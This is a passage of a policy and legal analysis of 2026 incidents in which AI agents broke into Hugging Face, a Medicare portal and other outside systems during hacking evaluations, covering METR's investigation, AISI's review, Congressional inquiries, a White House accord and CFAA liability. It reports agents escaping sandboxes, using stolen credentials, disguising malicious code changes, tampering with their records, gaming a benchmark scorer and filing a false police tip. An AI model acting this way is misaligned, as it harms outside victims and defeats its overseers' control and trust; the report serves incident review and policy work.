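METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is the fullest outside account of any of the incidents. OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR carried it out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the attack. METR had just proposed that companies log their agents' misbehaviour and that independent researchers investigate the worst incidents, or at least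 review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed. OpenAI added the last question. It was worth asking because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. It was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame onto the benchmark's designers.

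OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

#### What the investigators saw

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators also had a copy of the board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took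 no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

To check whether they had all the transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The test is sensible, but it relied on OpenAI's copy of the board being complete.

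The most serious gap was that METR could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. Anthropic's experience suggests that re-running the model could have mattered, since Anthropic realised that its first account of Claude's break-ins was too strong only after it re-ran Claude with altered evidence.

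METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reviewer check the transcript, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

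#### Who could edit the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI commented on matters other than confidentiality too, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

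METR kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important that the text did not mention, and reported that OpenAI had not. The investigators admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

#### What the report left open

The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that the agreement also ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes.

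OpenAI covered some of these matters in its own 37-page report, published the same day. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI was mostly left to assess its own conduct.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. Another called it limited but much better than having only the company's account, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had let the team back in twice when its data fell short.

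The critic is right about the terms, but the report is not a whitewash. METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive and described at length how the agents tried to tamper with their own records. The restrictions seem to have limited which questions METR could ask more than they softened its answers.

### The UK AI Security Institute's review of itself

In July, an agent operated by AISI, a British government body, tried to insert malicious code into a GitHub project. Britain has accident investigators for air, sea and rail, but none for AI, so AISI investigated its own incident.

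Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert. They stopped the tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Over the following days they went through all 122 test runs, using automated scans and expert readers.

AISI published its findings a week after the alert. By then it had told GitHub, helped remove what the agent had left behind, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had interacted with. OpenAI took far longer to warn the Australian government about the Medicare break-in.

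AISI also published a 35-page technical report, which listed five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Several were AISI's own choices, such as not telling the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. It promised monitoring that can block an agent during a test, tighter control of internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

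AISI asked METR for an outside review, and in August the two were still working out its scope. AISI was more open about its incident than the companies were about theirs, but it also decided for itself what to publish and whom to invite.

### Congress

Congressional committees can use subpoenas to demand documents and testimony. In this case members of Congress began by writing letters.

In August a group of House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for information. In their letter, published by Casar's office, they called for oversight hearings and a full investigation of the incident and OpenAI's culpability. A follow-up letter from Casar's office shows that OpenAI answered by pointing to its own publications and to METR's report on an investigation whose limits OpenAI had negotiated.

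Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*). He also asked for internal communications and complained that METR's team had "limited visibility" into what happened before and after the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

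Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent his own letter the same day. He asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators, and wanted answers by 24 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. In the letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), he cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given the investigators data on only one week. That is roughly accurate, because although the agreed period was two and a half weeks, almost every transcript METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

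#### The hearing on 30 September

Hawley chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, which held a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said that he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that Altman had declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The senators could question Chris Painter, METR's president, about the attack, but not Altman, whose company's agents had carried it out.

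Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require companies to have evaluators on the inside while developing models and using them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning. Evaluators already working at OpenAI might have noticed the agents' message boards in May, and they would not have had to negotiate access after the attack.

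The subcommittee did not agree on what to do. Several Republicans stressed the need to stay ahead of China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and information sharing. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, did not think the country could rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Hawley was planning a bill on liability for AI hacking, but another of his bills, co-sponsored by Blumenthal, is more relevant to oversight because it would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control. The programme could build the expertise that an investigator needs, although reconstructing a break-in is different work from testing a model.

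### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The day before the hearing, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord has four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

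- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** its staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor:** an independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

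The promise about hacking is clearly a response to the break-ins. The internal team might have made the most difference at OpenAI, where on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could in principle pursue a company that misled the public about keeping its promises.

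On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter later that month, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its work goes well beyond accidents, and its mandate included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

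#### The deadlines set in December

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published deadlines after the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
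| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

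Oddly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check them against. The standards are internal, so a company could set itself easy ones. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their reports go to the board committee, and the public will see the results only if a company chooses to publish them.

These commitments are still useful because an auditor with continuing access could find weak monitoring before an agent exploits it, whereas an accident investigator starts work only after an incident. But the accord assigns no one to investigate when the controls fail.

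### An accident board or voluntary review

The usual model for a stronger system is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The LessWrong commenter who disputed METR's independence wanted a neutral third party to have "NTSB-level access", and suggested that the law require it for incidents above a certain severity.

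The NTSB decides what to investigate, can subpoena evidence, and publishes its own conclusions. It cannot fine anyone, and its safety recommendations are not binding. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule would help with AI, where companies worry that an honest account of an accident will be used as evidence against them.

A board with similar powers could have removed most of METR's difficulties. It could have started with the agents' behaviour in May, asked why OpenAI restarted its tests in July, and demanded access to the research model. OpenAI could have asked the board to protect trade secrets but could not have decided what the board published. A board could also investigate companies that would never invite METR in. OpenAI agreed to an investigation when the attack was already famous, and a company with a less embarrassing incident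 has less reason to agree to one.

Supporters of voluntary review can point to its speed. METR published its report 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while a major NTSB investigation commonly takes one to two years, long enough for several generations of models to appear. Companies may also share more when they expect a fair hearing. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. If OpenAI's lawyers had expected a subpoena, they might have handed over only what the law required. Voluntary reviews can also uncover new incidents. Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

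A government would also struggle to staff a board, because few people can make sense of these transcripts and AI companies pay them very well. The NTSB supplements its own staff by letting manufacturers contribute technical expertise to an investigation, while it keeps control of the conclusions. An AI board could do the same with developers and groups such as METR.

The US has already tried something in between for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with members from government and industry but no subpoena power. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures, so an investigator that depends on cooperation can still reach conclusions a company dislikes. But the board was easy to disband. The department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American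 phone companies. A board created by Congress would have been harder to disband.

The case for a small statutory investigator seems stronger, provided it handles only the worst incidents, such as those in which an agent runs commands on an outsider's servers. Voluntary reviews could continue for the rest. The investigator should be separate from any agency that tests models, because the government's own experts may be the ones running the agent, as happened with AISI.

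Even without a new agency, a law could require developers to preserve the model, its transcripts and the test environment after a serious incident, and to let an outside investigator use them. OpenAI encrypted its research model instead of deleting it, so investigators may still be able to run the experiments that METR could not.

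## Whether an accidental AI intrusion is a crime under US hacking law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally get into a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers, but nobody at OpenAI meant them to, so the company probably did not break this law. That conclusion would change if somebody had ordered the break-in or knowingly let it continue. Earlier escapes make a company look worse, but they are better evidence of recklessness than of intention.

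Mills reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) that no prosecutor had brought charges over the break-ins by 13 October 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case. In August, law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* wrote that no court had decided how to judge intent when a program causes the intrusion. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) traces the problem to hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

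### The offences and the civil claim

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Two of its offences fit a break-in by an AI agent: obtaining information, in subsection (a)(2), and causing damage, in subsection (a)(5). The damage offence has three versions. The table follows the wording in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Provision | Act | Lack of authorisation | Mental element | Longest prison term, first offence |
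|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer and obtaining information from it | Access without authorisation, or beyond it | Intending the access | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Damage without authorisation | Knowing about the sending and intending the damage | 1 year, or 10 if the harm is serious enough; 20 for serious bodily injury and life for a death |
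| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer and causing damage | Access without authorisation | Intending the access and being reckless about the damage | 1 year, or 5 if the harm is serious enough |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer and causing damage and loss | Access without authorisation | Intending the access; none for the damage | 1 year |

The act applies to any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice this covers almost anything connected to the internet, and a computer abroad can qualify if its use affects American commerce. "Damage" is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. "Loss" is any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring the system. An intruder who only copies files may therefore cause large losses without causing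 any damage under the act.

The information offence becomes a five-year felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, or if the defendant acted for commercial gain or to further another crime or a civil wrong. For the first two damage offences, the ten-year and five-year maximums require one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more computers, or a threat to public health. The 20-year and life sentences under (a)(5)(A) apply to a defendant who attempts to cause, or knowingly or recklessly causes, serious bodily injury or death.

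Three of the four offences require the defendant to intend the access. The fourth, (a)(5)(A), requires the defendant to intend the damage. It does not mention access, so it can cover someone who emails a virus. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the information offence, and the Senate committee behind the change said it wanted to exclude people who had got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

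Under subsection (g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator for compensation or a court order, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The victim must also show one of five harms listed in the statute. A $5,000 loss is usually the easiest to prove, but a victim who relies on that alone can recover only economic damages. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, but the victim must still prove a violation, including the required intent. Subsection (g) also rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim would struggle to use it to sue a developer for building a model carelessly.

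### What counts as authorisation

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not committed a crime under the CFAA when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorisation.

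These decisions protect an operator whose agent misuses something open to everyone. For example, Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a public form, which would probably not be an offence under section 1030(a)(2) even if a person had done it on purpose. The decisions would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents ran commands on production servers that were closed to outsiders.

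The agents used real login credentials, which Hugging Face's users had left exposed. In June, the law professor Orin Kerr restated his test for borrowed credentials in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026). Under this test, someone who logs in with another person's credentials is authorised only while acting on that person's behalf. Nobody at Hugging Face had asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, so finding the credentials did not give them the right to log in.

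The Medicare portal is a slightly harder case because the agent needed no password. But the public page was meant to supply statistics, and the agent used it to run instructions on the server. Federal prosecutors already reject the idea that a flaw amounts to permission. In its policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Department of Justice notes that in violations of the law, the victim's technology has often "permitted" the access in a technical sense.

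That policy, which the department last updated in May 2022, also limits when prosecutors will bring a charge. For access without authorisation, it sets three conditions:

- Nobody with the power to give permission had allowed the defendant to access the computer under any circumstances.
- The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.
- A prosecution would serve the department's goals of promoting privacy and cybersecurity.

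Prosecutors can prove the defendant's knowledge with evidence of security technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. They can also use a written warning to the defendant, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. The policy is guidance for government lawyers. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind a company that sues under subsection (g).

### The Hugging Face attack, element by element

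Most of the elements are easy to show. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code without permission, so they accessed protected computers without authorisation and obtained information. They also altered one repository, which counts as damage because it impairs the integrity of data. Hugging Face then had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, which must have cost far more than $5,000. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the same conduct would probably have broken the CFAA if a human had done it.

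Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at a Senate hearing in September taking any of the long reports on the attack and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

In their written reasoning, some of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and Claude expressed similar doubts before it published its malicious package. If a human defendant had written such statements, they could prove under the Justice Department's policy that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. But an AI model cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company had the same knowledge.

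Ohm said at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking law, Roll Call reported. He was not claiming that OpenAI is guilty. His comparison shows that a prosecutor would have every element of the crime if the agents had been people, and lacks only intent because they were software.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into the target programs in the ExploitGym benchmark. That was not a criminal intention that could carry over to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test machines. Criminal law does sometimes carry an intention over from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder, but in that case shooting at the first person was already a crime.

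The remaining damage offence, (a)(5)(A), also fits poorly. OpenAI ran the systems that sent the malicious code, but someone there would have had to intend the code to damage Hugging Face, and nothing public suggests that anyone did. Hugging Face would face the same difficulty if it sued under subsection (g). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, though he worries about agents whose creators are not accountable for the agents' actions.

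### Recklessness, wilful blindness and employers' liability

#### Recklessness

Lawyers at Ballard Spahr made the most direct case for prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that OpenAI may have been reckless under section 1030(a)(5)(B) because it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, deliberately switched off its safeguards and left it with a restricted route to the internet.

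There is good evidence that OpenAI was reckless in the ordinary sense. It restarted the tests in July despite the earlier escapes through Artifactory. The ExploitGym researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, had also published a relevant warning on 11 May. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in their tests, but 90 didn't count because it used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. This showed that agents would use methods other than the one assigned, although exploiting another vulnerability in a test program is quite different from attacking an outside company.

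The wording of the offence is a problem for this theory. Under (a)(5)(B), a defendant must *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* cause damage. Reckless access is not enough, and the access at Hugging Face was accidental.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on have the same limit, because both defendants meant to reach the computers and only the damage was unintended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that he had designed to get into other people's computers. It spread across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached, which he had not intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker chose to send a remote software update to cars, and the update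 caused damage that Porsche had not intended. A court allowed the owner's claim to proceed.

Morris did not choose individual computers or steer his program once it was running, so a defendant need not know in advance which computer a program will enter. An operator who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would be in much the same position. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its agents specific targets and tried, though poorly, to keep them away from everything else.

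#### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this doctrine could matter for a company that deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they achieve their results.

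The doctrine would fit a developer that suspected its agents were inside other companies' systems and turned off its logs so that nobody could check. OpenAI's failures look like carelessness, since its staff misjudged one alert and failed to connect others. The doctrine also substitutes for proof of knowledge, while the CFAA requires intent. It might satisfy the Justice Department's condition that the defendant knew the relevant facts, but a judge would still have to decide whether that was enough for intentional access.

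#### An employer's liability for its employees

If an employee of an American company breaks the law while doing their job, and at least partly to benefit the company, prosecutors can charge the company too. The CFAA counts corporations as persons, so OpenAI could be a defendant. These rules make Ohm's comparison damaging, because a company whose 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face while trying to complete an assigned test would be in serious legal trouble.

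But the rule transfers guilt from a person who has committed a crime. An AI agent is an "agent" only in the technical sense, and if software cannot commit an offence, it has no guilt to transfer. A prosecutor would have to look for a guilty person among the researchers who started the tests, the on-call staff who let a suspicious run continue in June, and whoever approved the restart in July. None of them is known to have wanted an agent to enter anyone else's system.

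Some courts have added together what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. A court that did this could find that OpenAI knew its agents kept escaping, even if no single employee understood how often. That would not show that anybody knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and courts have been much more reluctant to combine different employees' states of mind to find that a company had intent.

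The developer is even less likely to be liable when somebody else runs the agent. According to a Just Security essay on generative AI and criminal law, a person who helps with a crime generally has to intend to further it, and that intent is difficult to prove against a company whose product has many legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic supplied the model but did not run the test in which the UK AI Security Institute's agent tried to slip malicious code into a GitHub project.

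### Changing the facts

#### A user who orders a break-in

If a user tells an agent to break into a company's systems and it does, the user has committed the offence. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. Alston & Bird's lawyers expect courts to see the agent as a tool. It should not matter that the agent chose the target server or worked out the method, because the user intended an unauthorised break-in.

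Vague instructions are harder to judge, such as when a user tells an agent with strong hacking skills to get a competitor's prices by any means available. Alston & Bird would ask whether the instruction made a break-in foreseeable enough that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. An innocent request should not meet that test. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked its agent to find out how much the government spent on skin medicines, and nobody would normally understand that as a request to attack a server.

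#### A laboratory surprised by its first escape

A defendant has the strongest defence when neither the developer nor the operator expected an intrusion. Anthropic's first break-ins are a clearer example than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's staff believed that the test machines had no internet connection. A person who thinks an outside computer is unreachable can hardly intend to access it. Anthropic may have been negligent in not checking the connection, but negligence is not enough for any of the four offences.

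#### The same laboratory after several escapes

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law who works on cybersecurity and AI governance, thinks only the first organisation could argue in its defence that it did not know its agents might do this. "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore," he told Johnson. He accepted, though, that applying the CFAA could be complicated.

What each company knew at the time matters more than the order of events. Anthropic's earliest known break-in came months before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff did not know about it until August. Kajunju's argument is strong for anything that happened after late July, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures had made the danger public. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that by early August, OpenAI was investigating further cases in which agents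 had escaped.

Repetition mainly proves that a company knew about a risk. Break-ins were rare in Anthropic's evaluations. If the company had repeated all the runs unchanged, it could have expected a few more break-ins, but would have had no reason to expect one in any particular run. Criminal law normally classes awareness of such a risk as recklessness. A construction company that puts up enough tall buildings knows that a worker will probably die on one of them, but it is not guilty of knowingly killing anybody.

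The argument is stronger when an attack is more likely. In Anthropic's replica exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. A laboratory that knew this and then gave the model the same exercise with a live internet connection would be close to knowing that it would attack somebody. Even then, a defence lawyer could point out that in 1986 Congress changed the requirement for the information offence from knowing access to intentional access.

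Alston & Bird lists other facts that would count against an operator, including ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions. OpenAI's record before the July attack includes versions of the first two. As far as anyone has shown, its staff knew by then only that agents were getting out of their sandboxes and had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. They did not know that an agent had broken into the Medicare portal in June.

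A company would face much greater legal risk if it found its agent inside an outsider's system and left it running, because somebody at the company would then know that the access was unauthorised and be choosing to continue it. An operator alerted to such an intrusion should stop the agent immediately, to protect itself as well as the victim.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can find and buy products for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity carried on and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon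 block it, so Amazon sued in November 2025. A trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order.

The decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The judges reasoned that the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

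Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook's site without permission. The judges found that case different because it was mainly about authorisation and had assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's theory might have made ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

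The attack on Hugging Face differs from the Perplexity case in two ways. No user had asked for anything at Hugging Face, so a court could not attribute the access to a customer. The traffic also came from agents that OpenAI was running on its own systems, sometimes through outside services the agents had taken over, whereas Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different when an agent connects directly to someone else's servers.

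The ruling could therefore help a prosecutor prove access but make the mental element harder to prove. If an agent is a tool, the obvious party to have accessed the computer is the organisation using it, which was OpenAI in the Hugging Face intrusion. But a tool has no intentions, so a court that took this view could not use the agent's reasoning to establish the mental element.

The ruling is also narrow. It dealt with a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the trial court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including for civil wrongs. They reached the same result under California's hacking statute. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what the provider of an agent does for its users. At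 some point the provider becomes the one who is acting, but nobody can yet say where that point is.

### Whether prosecutors would bring a case

Leonard Bailey used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped develop the department's policies on charging security researchers. He told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," referring to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes this view as the general consensus, since the act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

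Techdirt adds that the attacks did little real damage, unlike Morris's program. That is a reason for a prosecutor not to bring charges, but it would be a weak defence at trial, because the information offence requires no damage and the damage offences cover any impairment of data or systems.

The department's list of factors could support or weigh against prosecution. Prosecutors should consider the need for deterrence, which is greater when the conduct is a new kind of crime or uses a novel technique. They should also consider the sensitivity of the system and any wider effect on national security or critical infrastructure. TechCrunch, as quoted by Techdirt, wrote that an attack on critical infrastructure would make an easier case, and that the department might be keener to charge a Chinese company than one "on its own doorstep".

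Prosecutors are supposed to decline a case if the defendant intended good-faith security research and did nothing else. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that type of system safer. OpenAI could say that it was testing a model's hacking ability for safety reasons, but the agents were on Hugging Face's servers to trick the software that was scoring them. The exception fits OpenAI's purpose in running the evaluation much better than it fits what the agents did there.

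Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards, and they advise clients to record their reasons for each such test before deciding to run it. But the order does not change the offences, as Alston & Bird notes, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that a human intended the access.

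### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley and his Democratic colleague Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the offences in the CFAA and set separate tests for operators and developers. The fullest public summary is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
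| Mental element | Knowing that the agent will do so | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent is capable of hacking |
| Liability | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Currently, only federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA. Murphy said that executives could face prison. Hawley compared agents to any other product, telling the Senate hearing that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" if they made it recklessly and it does serious harm.

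The developer test would resolve most of the difficulty in the Hugging Face case, because prosecutors would not have to prove that a human wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a jury could consider the flaws in Artifactory, the alert in June and the restart in July. However, the Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not criminalize the 2026 attacks.

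The operator test seems weaker, at least as summarised. It requires an operator to know that its agent will recklessly cause harm, so an operator could still say that the first escape was a surprise. Kajunju's argument about repetition would then matter much more, since the test is about knowledge and not intention. A court would also have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. Hawley had earlier described a simpler rule, under which users would be liable for reckless deployment.

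The bill's value to victims depends largely on how it treats the existing civil claim. Subsection (g) bars suits over negligently designed software, and a suit claiming that a developer failed to build in reasonable safeguards closely resembles that kind of suit. Unless the bill removes that bar for AI agents, a company in Hugging Face's position might have to rely on an attorney general to act.

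#### Objections to the bill

Bailey doubts that amending the act would necessarily help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. A rule written around "AI agents" could become outdated, and it would treat a company differently depending on whether its runaway program used a language model. This concern about drafting is fair, but a general offence of recklessly releasing software that breaks into other people's computers would avoid it. That offence would also cover someone who released a worm as Morris did.

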